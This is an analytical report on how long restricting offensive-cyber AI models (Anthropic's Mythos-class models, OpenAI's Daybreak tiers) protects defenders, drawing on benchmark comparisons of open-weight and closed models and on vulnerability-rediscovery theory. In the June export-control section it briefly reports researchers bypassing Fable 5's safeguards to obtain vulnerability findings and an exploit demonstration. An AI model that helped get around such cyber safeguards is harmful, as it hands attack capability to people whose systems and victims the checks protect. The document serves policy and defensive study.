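# How Much Time Restricting Access to Offensive Cyber AI Models Buys Defenders

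## Gated cyber models and what "buying time" means

Gated access means releasing an AI model only to users its developer has selected or verified. In 2026 the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI applied it to models that can find and exploit flaws in software. They reasoned that defenders who get such a model first can repair their systems before attackers have anything comparable. This buys time until attackers get an equivalent model, and the value of that time depends on how far defenders get in finding flaws, fixing them and installing the fixes.

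On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to members of a new initiative, and that it had no plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use. In a few weeks of running the model on widely used programs, it had found thousands of flaws unknown to the programs' developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected such capabilities to spread before long, possibly to people who would be less careful with them.

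### One flaw, from discovery to repair

One of those flaws was in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security that people use to run firewalls. For 27 years, its code contained a mistake that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine just by connecting to it. A mistake that somebody can use to break a system's security is a vulnerability. A program that makes the connection and causes the crash is an exploit. The mistake was a zero-day while OpenBSD's maintainers did not know about it and so had no fix. Anthropic found it with Mythos Preview and told the maintainers, who wrote a patch, meaning a corrected version of the code.

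A patch protects only those who install it. If a hospital runs its firewall on OpenBSD and installs a patch three weeks after its release, those three weeks are its patch gap. During that time the vulnerability is an N-day: outsiders know of it or can work it out, but the hospital's firewall still has it. An attacker does not have to find the vulnerability from scratch. They can reverse engineer the patch by comparing the code before and after it to locate the mistake, and then write an exploit.

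An AI model consists mostly of numbers called parameters or weights. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights on servers they control, so they can watch how people use a model and cut off a customer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it privately and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot take it back.

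### The idea of differential access

Policy researchers proposed something close to Glasswing eleven months before it existed. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) trace the idea to a May 2025 report in which they and their colleagues coined the term "differential access" for shaping who gets advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders have an advantage over attackers.

The 2025 report began by criticizing developers for deciding whether to release a capability based on what harm people could do with it, while seldom asking which defenders could use it safely. Refusing everyone would not permanently stop determined adversaries from getting such capabilities. They could use open models just behind the best ones or steal a leading model, and an intelligence service could build its own. Defenders without the tool would then face attackers who had it, which the researchers called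 an "offensive overhang".

They proposed three levels of access. A developer should promote access to low-risk capabilities, by releasing them openly or helping defenders adopt them. It should manage access to riskier ones by checking who its customers are and controlling what each can do. It should deny access to the most dangerous by default and admit only a select few. Some defenders get access at every level, with priority based on how securely they can handle the tool and how much else relies on them. One scheme in the report was a "rapid response force of keystone defenders", a small coalition that would use AI to test and patch the software on which everyone else depends. The candidates included Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which became Glasswing partners.

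The argument for this order is that AI has made finding vulnerabilities much faster, while developers must still test each patch to make sure it does not break working systems, and administrators downstream must test it again. If everyone gets the discovery tool on the same day, flaws surface faster than people can repair them. A delay lets some of the repairs happen first. Ee and Kraprayoon borrow the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. They compare it to a pandemic lockdown, which is useful only if someone is making and distributing vaccines. They also concede that the buffer has drawbacks, including slower access for everyone outside the chosen group. The original case for gating therefore depended on having a plan for using the delay.

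### The gated programmes of 2026

OpenAI's gate is older than Anthropic's and works differently. On 5 February 2026 the company launched a pilot, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Users who proved their identity met fewer refusals when using GPT-5.3-Codex for security work, and selected organisations could ask for more permissive models. A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It gave the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

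OpenAI followed with GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May, in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says this first version was not intended to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5, only to refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. OpenAI was therefore limiting who could use a model with fewer refusals, whereas Anthropic had withheld an entire model in April.

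The size of that difference in permission became public in August, when OpenAI split its programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives vetted defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, and Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of test requests for advanced work such as chaining exploits together. The ordinary Sol responded to 1.5% and the Blue version to 2%, so admission to the lower tier made almost no difference for the most offensive tasks.

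OpenAI used both kinds of gate for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rates "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means that, with suitable tools, the model can find unknown flaws and devise exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen safeguards, according to its *Path to Astra*. On 3 September it released the model to Daybreak organisations, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers, including the US government, received full use of the model's cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to name the organisations in the group and said it would admit more once it was confident in the model's calibration.

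On 9 June Anthropic released a successor to Mythos Preview, its April model, under two names. Claude Mythos 5 is for vetted partners and has the cyber safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5 is the same underlying model for everyone else, with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users ask. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 "Mythos-class" models. It kept the pairing for versions 5.1, in September, and 5.2, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that Mythos 5.2 is still for vetted organisations only.

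Between those releases Anthropic widened access in stages. It announced about 150 more partners in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), most of which provide critical infrastructure to others. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the next stage, which began in August and let business customers run Mythos 5 inside a scanning product. These customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot prompt the model themselves. In October Anthropic replaced the partner list with an application process.

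| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What they could use | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 2 June | About 150 more, once they met security requirements | Mythos Preview | 56 |
| 9 June | The general public | Fable 5, with cyber requests diverted | 63 |
| 21 August | Enterprise customers | Mythos 5 scans of their own code | 136 |
| 6 October | Verified organisations and individuals, by application | Mythos 5.1, with limits that depend on the tier | 182 |

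The partners' lead was slightly longer than the day counts, because many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement.

Under the October terms now in force, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Defense Access covers work like analysing malware and confirming that a reported vulnerability is real. Individuals, such as independent researchers and maintainers of open-source software, can apply for it with a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days. Red Team Access also allows exploit development and authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, but it is open only to organisations, with at most 75 users each. Specialized Access is for testing power grids, interbank transfers and similar systems. It allows 25 users, and the US government takes part in every review. Glasswing's members moved into this tier.

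Two episodes in June show how hard it was to plan around the gate. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. Seven days later it released Fable 5 and described the model's safeguards as robust enough. Then on 12 June the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a set of US organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved their access on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Defenders went without Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, and the order did not slow attackers who were using other tools.

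A developer of open-weight models has much less control over access. Z.ai, a Chinese company, delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 by two weeks, but once they were out, it could not screen users or adjust tiers of access.

### The access window and the head start

In August, Anthropic wrote that Glasswing had given defenders time to make repairs before similar models were generally available "or reaching malicious actors". These two events can happen at different times, and the difference matters for what follows.

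The access window, which the developer sets, is the period between selected defenders' first use of a model and its general release. The head start is the period between those defenders' first use of a capability and attackers' first use of a comparable one, by any route. The developer can influence the head start but does not set it, because attackers can use a substitute, meaning any other model or tool good enough for the same task.

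Suppose a developer gives chosen defenders access to a model on 1 January and schedules general release for 1 July, an access window of six months. On 1 May, another company publishes an open-weight model that finds the same sorts of flaws. The defenders' head start was therefore four months. During May and June, the restriction still keeps the original model from the public, but attackers can get the capability from the open-weight model.

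On that calendar, defenders find one flaw on 1 February, the maintainers publish a patch on 1 March, and a hospital installs it on 10 April, three weeks before the substitute appears. Defenders find a second flaw on 1 April. Its patch comes out on 10 May, and the hospital installs it on 20 June. Both repairs fall inside the six-month window, so a developer counting repairs on 1 July would record two successes. But from 1 May an attacker with the substitute could have found the second flaw independently, and from 10 May could have worked it out from the patch. The hospital was exposed for seven weeks while access to the gated model was still restricted.

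Counting from the defenders' first day, the relation is

head start = min(*R*, *S*, *L*)

where *R* is the day of general release, *S* the day attackers first use an adequate substitute, and *L* the day they obtain the gated model itself through theft or a leak. If the developer releases the model with safeguards that hold, *R* drops out and the head start can outlast the access window. Anthropic was betting on this with Fable 5. The same reasoning applies to rivals. On 12 July, 96 days after Glasswing began, the software developer Simon Willison judged OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to be "clearly a Fable/Mythos class model" (Willison (2026) was writing about subscription terms, and ran no security test). Anthropic had predicted in June that many other companies would have such models within six to twelve months. One of them apparently got there in under six weeks, although Sol's refusals meant that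 its arrival did not by itself put the capability in attackers' hands.

*S* also varies from task to task. The June export controls followed a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and produce a working demonstration of an exploit for one. Anthropic gave the same problems to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, all identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, so it had an interest in this result. If the result is correct, the head start on those flaws was zero, though it may have been longer on harder ones.

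For early access to protect a given machine, defenders must first get the model and discover the flaw, then the maintainers must fix it, and then the machine's owner must install the fix. Attackers may get a working exploit before this sequence is complete. Other developers may catch up, which gives attackers their own tool for finding flaws. An attacker may rediscover the flaw before the maintainers fix it, with or without a strong model. The gated model, or an exploit built with it, may leak. Once the patch is public, attackers can reverse-engineer it and attack machines that don't have it yet. The owner is safe from an attack through that flaw only if they install the fix before any of these routes yields a working exploit.

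## How quickly rival and open-weight models catch up

Attackers can use a substitute for a gated model only after somebody has built one. Researchers measure this delay as a catch-up lag, which is the time between the release of a leading model and the release of a later one that performs as well on a given test.

To measure the lag, researchers give the same test to new and older models. The lag is the time between a new model's release and the release of the first leading model that scored at least as high. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, gives an example from general benchmarks. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that matched several of o1-preview's scores, on 20 January 2025. On those tests the lag was 130 days, or 4.3 months.

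For a given score *s*, the relation is

lag(*s*) = *F*(*s*) − *C*(*s*)

where *C*(*s*) is the date when a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, first reached that score, and *F*(*s*) is the date when a follower did. Until some follower reaches *s*, the lag has no value, only a minimum that grows by a day every day. The LessWrong analysts therefore measured gaps that open-weight models had already closed. Defenders want to know how long a gap that has just opened will last, and past lags help with that only if both groups keep advancing at roughly the same relative pace.

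### What tests of GLM-5.2 found

The most detailed public measurement for cybersecurity is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI has tracked the cyber skills of leading models since 2023. For this paper it evaluated two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro (released in April) and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (released in June), each arguably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

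AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks in skills such as attacking web applications, reverse-engineering programs and breaking cryptography. Eighteen were easy enough for a technical person with little security experience, such as a data analyst. Another 25 were at the level of an apprentice, 19 needed a practitioner with three to ten years in the field, and 8 needed an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

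GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

The second test was a 32-step attack on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The intruder starts with a foothold in the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled, and got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among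 the leaders in cybersecurity even when it was new.

AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months comes from these two tests. Its internal tests had shown lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has only a few such networks. When a model stalls on one, it is also hard to tell whether it lacked a particular hacking skill or failed to keep a long plan going.

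The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' list prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so an attacker may pay a different amount.

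The study has some limits as a guide for defenders. The simulated networks had no staff defending them, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The closed models that the open-weight models matched were all older than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, whose gains in April were among the largest AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those gains.

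The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 in the same month with different tasks and got nearly the same answer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines four cyber benchmarks using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is then

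*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. This allows it to compare models that took different tests, because a given success rate counts for more on hard tasks than on easy ones. GLM-5.2's estimated cyber ability was close to that of Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a lag of 131 days, or 4.3 months.

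GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 but was still far behind April's models. ExploitBench, one of CAISI's four benchmarks, tests models on 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It can earn up to 16 flags per flaw, for steps ranging from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code on the target. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the flags, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%.

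Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 5.7 months. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus used 291 tasks and worked with ten professional security experts. It measured the task length, in hours of expert work, at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and it had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The lag and the doubling time are separate measurements that happen to match, and together they imply that the best open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

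A few tests showed no lag. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that evaluations by two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had put GLM-5.2 level with leading US models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. (Graphistry's researchers suspected that Z.ai had trained it on the outputs of American models.)

Depending on the test, GLM-5.2 was level with the leading models, four months behind or nearly seven months behind. Much of the difference comes from the length of the tasks. A short task with a clear goal needs one or two skills, while an intrusion across a network requires the model to plan, recover from mistakes and remember what it has done. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security firm Irregular, which ran the model on its own machines, also found that it did best on bounded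 technical tasks and less well on multi-stage attacks and open-ended research against real targets.

The most recent estimate, from Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, is that a newer model, GLM-5.3, lags by 6 to 7 months. They measured this on the research group Epoch AI's cyber index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The lag looks like the longest of the whole-field estimates, but Epoch AI counted it from a different date.

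| Who measured | Open-weight model | Test | Closed level it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four benchmarks combined | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open-weight models up to early 2026 | 291 tasks timed against experts | Not a single model | 5.7 months |
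| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months, counted from October |

### Did GLM-5.3 reach the level of Mythos Preview?

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Even so, Z.ai wrote on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training.

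The table sets Z.ai's results beside scores for the closed models. A dash means that no comparable figure was available.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (known flaws reproduced) | 77.2% | 84.5% | – | 83.1% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (flags captured) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (exploits built in 2 hours) | 29 | 105 | 120 | 157 | 181 | 216 |
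| ExploitGym (exploits built in 6 hours) | 39 | 130 | – | – | 247 | 293 |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | – | 160 | 162 | 165 | – | – |

Z.ai labels the Mythos 5 column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". The fallback, Opus 4.8, scored only 40.0% on ExploitBench, so the column's 78.0% must come mostly from the underlying model that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5, which makes this in effect a comparison with Mythos 5.

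GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than every other model on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 past flaws in real programs. The model gets a description of each flaw and must write an input that triggers it and crashes the program. The 83.1% for Mythos Preview comes from Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) and appears to be a score on the same test. However, the benchmark is no longer useful for distinguishing between strong models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw, and its researchers suspected that the leading models were already near the highest achievable score. GLM-5.3's 0.7-point lead over Mythos 5 therefore shows little more than that the two are roughly equal on this kind of task.

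GLM-5.3 fell behind Mythos 5 at building exploits. On ExploitBench, it captured 54.4% of the flags, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit real flaws to run its own code on a target with standard protections switched off. It includes almost 900 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs. Given six hours per flaw, GLM-5.3 succeeded 130 times and Mythos 5 247 times.

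However, the lead time for Glasswing's defenders began with Mythos Preview, which came out two months before Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was only about three points behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, but GLM-5.3's score comes from Z.ai and Mythos Preview's from CAISI. Z.ai's setup gives slightly higher scores. GLM-5.2 got 24.4% from Z.ai and 21.4% from CAISI, and Opus 4.8 got 40.0% and 38.1%. Correcting for that would put GLM-5.3 at roughly 52%, about five points behind Mythos Preview and well ahead of GPT-5.5. CAISI's score for Mythos Preview may also be too low, since the 21-point gap between it and Mythos 5 is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 as only modestly better on cyber tasks.

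Results on the ExploitGym benchmark are clearer. *ExploitGym* (2026), the paper that introduced it, reports that Mythos Preview built 157 exploits within two hours and GPT-5.5 built 120. GLM-5.3 built 105, a third fewer than Mythos Preview. Z.ai used 869 of the benchmark's 898 flaws and adjusted the time limit for each model's typical speed, but neither change looks large enough to explain the gap.

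Epoch AI's index also places GLM-5.3 below both models. Its scores show that Epoch AI counted the lag of 6 to 7 months back from mid-October, when it published the estimate, rather than from August, when Z.ai announced the model. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April), whereas counting from August would point to a closed model from January or February. The estimate is therefore the age of the capability that people could download in October. Measured from release to release, the lag was shorter. Closed models first reached 157 in March and 160 in April, and GLM-5.3 reached both in August, so the lag was about five months at the first score and a little over four at the second.

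GLM-5.3 reached a score of 160 four months after Mythos Preview passed that level, but it did not match Mythos Preview, which scored 165. No open-weight model had reached 165 by 16 October, when Epoch AI published its estimate, 192 days after Mythos Preview did. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores on the index rest on only a few tests, which matters when the differences are this small. But ExploitGym and the index both indicate that GLM-5.3 still trailed Mythos Preview, and ExploitBench leans the same way. GLM-5.3 had caught up at reproducing known flaws but not at building exploits.

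None of these benchmarks measures the ability to find previously unknown flaws, which was Glasswing's main focus. Epoch AI could not find a public test of this skill that the best models had not already saturated. The evidence it did find suggests that Mythos Preview's lead was smaller in discovery. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. When Mythos Preview examined curl, heavily audited software that several AI tools had already scanned, it found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, some of them in the Linux kernel. Open-weight models may therefore have been closer behind in discovery than in exploitation, but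 nobody has measured the difference.

### Rival closed models

Companies that keep their weights private caught up with Mythos Preview sooner. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month as Mythos Preview, and at the end of April AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step network attack in 2 of 10 runs. Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the attack, had done so in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of shorter hacking challenges. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

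This was partly a misunderstanding about versions. AISI had tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy saved partway through development, while Glasswing's partners had a stronger one. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint was the first model to complete both of its simulated networks. According to Epoch AI, it completed the second network in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model failed all ten. CAISI also found Mythos Preview well ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits, although GPT-5.5 solved more of a set of hard hacking puzzles (70.5% to 65.6%).

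OpenAI closed the remaining gap with GPT-5.6 Sol, released by 12 July. In Z.ai's table, Sol built 216 exploits in two hours on ExploitGym, compared with 157 for Mythos Preview in the benchmark's own paper. On ExploitBench, Sol was within two points of Mythos 5. So a rival with similar resources needed about three months at most to match Mythos Preview at its strongest skill, while open-weight developers had not matched it after six months.

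Testers usually switch off a closed model's safeguards to measure its full ability, and ordinary customers do not get that version. A rival closed model that matches the restricted one in these tests therefore does not by itself end defenders' head start, but it gives attackers another company to steal from and another set of safeguards to break.

### The spring forecasts

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Logan Graham, the head of its frontier red team, estimated in an Axios interview that other AI companies would release models with similar capabilities in six to eighteen months. His forecast was widely reported, but it did not include a separate figure for open-weight models. The Axios article also reported that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model, so the forecast was in some doubt from the start.

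Graham's forecast overestimated how long closed models would take to catch up. The earliest date in its range was 7 October, but GPT-5.6 Sol was available almost three months earlier. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* repeated a report that OpenAI was about six months behind, which was also too long, at roughly double the actual gap.

The security company Palo Alto Networks, one of Glasswing's partners, expected a shorter interval of three to five months, which would end between early July and early September if counted from 7 April. Sol arrived near the start of that period and GLM-5.3 during it. The forecast was about right for closed rivals, but for open-weight models it was right only about the skills in which GLM-5.3 had caught up.

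*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cited an estimate that Chinese models were seven months behind American ones. If that applied to Mythos Preview, Chinese developers would match it in early November. In mid-October, GLM-5.3 was five points short on Epoch AI's index, which is compatible with that date but does not confirm it. Graham's range would also be compatible with this result if it were applied to open-weight models, though Graham never did so.

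### Why the lag can mislead

Comparing release dates leaves out the time that developers spend testing finished models. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that this is probably the largest reason Chinese companies seem to keep up. Lambert says OpenAI and Anthropic take months to release a model and Z.ai probably takes days, so Z.ai can keep improving its model while the American companies are still testing theirs. If so, the technical gap is longer than the gap between release dates.

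But defenders only gain from that extra time if they are using the model. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and gives it to defenders in April, and an open-weight developer finishes and publishes an equally capable one in August. The technical gap is seven months, but the defenders' head start is four. Giving defenders access earlier would lengthen their head start, and longer internal testing without them would shorten it. Unreleased models can also make the lag look longer than it is, because comparisons will not include a strong model that an intelligence service builds and keeps secret.

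Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, either on purpose or by training on similar material. The LessWrong analysts compared eight benchmarks whose contents are mostly private with nine public ones. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. These benchmarks tested general ability, so the figures do not carry over directly to hacking. CAISI saw something similar with GLM-5.2. Z.ai had described the model's coding as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's unpublished software engineering test.

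CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym are all public, so GLM-5.3 may be further behind in practice than its scores suggest. Lambert thinks Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic, partly because they affect its share price, but he considers the published scores genuine. Some of the difference between private and public tests can be explained by hosting, since private testers often reach open-weight models through outside companies whose faulty setups can make a model look weaker. CAISI guarded against this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproducing two of Z.ai's published results.

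Models also do better when testers give them more time, more money or better tools. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3-Codex could handle 3.1-hour tasks with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. On ExploitGym, the open-weight Kimi K3 went from 36 exploits to 70 when Z.ai allowed six hours instead of two. If attackers put more effort into an open-weight model than its testers did, they reach a given capability earlier than the measured lag implies. The same effort would improve a closed model too, so its effect on the gap depends on which side is willing to spend more.

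The average time rivals take to catch up is least reliable after a sudden jump in ability, such as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview's cyber ability was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On Anthropic's index of general ability, it gained about eight points over Opus 4.6 in two months. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculates that a gain of that size had previously taken about six months.

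If open-weight developers stay 4 to 7 months behind the leading models, they would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. If they instead stay 4 to 7 months behind the old trend, which reaches Mythos Preview's level in November 2026, they would match it between March and June 2027. Using the ends of Epoch AI's interval widens this second estimate to between November 2026 and December 2027.

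GLM-5.3 was already ahead of the second path. In August it was two points below GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI had judged to be three months ahead of trend in April. GLM-5.3 was also a jump over GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released 59 days earlier. It more than doubled that model's ExploitBench score and more than tripled its two-hour ExploitGym count. A projection made in July from GLM-5.2's results would have been much too low. The first path, which puts parity between August and November, therefore fits the evidence better, although GLM-5.3 did not reach parity in the early part of that range.

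Attackers may not need a model as capable as the best ones, so even a perfect measurement of parity would not show when they have what they need. In a joint test in July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Moonshot's Kimi K3 far behind the leaders. It never achieved the most serious kind of exploit on ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best models did so on 20 on average. In the 32-step network attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic announced the first model that could complete the attack.

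A success rate of one in ten may be enough for a criminal who can keep trying. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. On a real network, failed attempts might alert the defenders, which the simulation did not account for. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

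Experts can make do with even weaker models, so for some tasks open-weight models became usable substitutes before they matched the restricted ones. A column in Lawfare argued that open-weight models could not yet run fully automated campaigns on request, but were already speeding up expert users' attacks and searches for vulnerabilities. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits, although it trailed Mythos Preview at building exploits.

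## How often two parties find the same vulnerability

Early access protects people if the flaws defenders fix are mostly the same ones an attacker with a capable model would find. The fixes make little difference to an attacker who finds different flaws. When someone independently finds a vulnerability that another party already knows about, researchers call it rediscovery, or a bug collision.

Suppose defenders find 100 flaws in a web server, and attackers working independently would find only two of them within a year. Fixing all 100 would prevent few attacks, and the defenders could keep the flaws secret for months at little risk. If attackers would find 60 of them, the same repairs would prevent far more attacks, and each week of delay would give attackers more time to find and exploit the flaws before they are fixed.

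### The argument about random discovery

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that finding and publishing flaws might not reduce attacks. A published fix alerts attackers to the flaw, and they can then attack everyone who has not installed the fix. Rescorla called the cost of those attacks *C*pub. If an attacker finds the flaw first, users also suffer secret attacks until someone else notices, and he called the cost of these *C*priv.

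A researcher who reports a flaw therefore brings on *C*pub for certain. If the researcher stays silent, users suffer nothing unless an attacker rediscovers the flaw, and then they bear both costs. Reporting reduces the expected harm only if

*p*r × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub

where *p*r is the probability of rediscovery. If the secret attacks would cost four times as much as the public ones, reporting is worthwhile when *p*r is above 20%. If they would cost the same, it has to be above 50%.

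To estimate *p*r, Rescorla assumed that people find flaws at random, with each remaining flaw equally likely to be found next. The probability that anyone finds a given flaw during the software's life is then the number of flaws found divided by the number that exist. If a program has 10,000 flaws and people find 500 of them, the chance of rediscovery is at most 5%. Rescorla found little sign that discoveries in real programs were slowing down as the flaws ran out, and concluded that the supply was practically endless and rediscovery rare.

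Rescorla acknowledged that the result depends on the assumption of randomness. If researchers always found flaws in the same order, somebody else would soon find any flaw that the first finder kept quiet about. He thought the assumption was roughly right because different researchers examine different parts of a program. Christopher Cramer, writing on the Bugtraq mailing list in January 2004, objected to deriving a near-zero probability of rediscovery from the large number of bugs. Another critic said his experience suggested a strong overlap between the bugs he found and those others found. Rescorla replied that rediscovery was an open question that needed more study.

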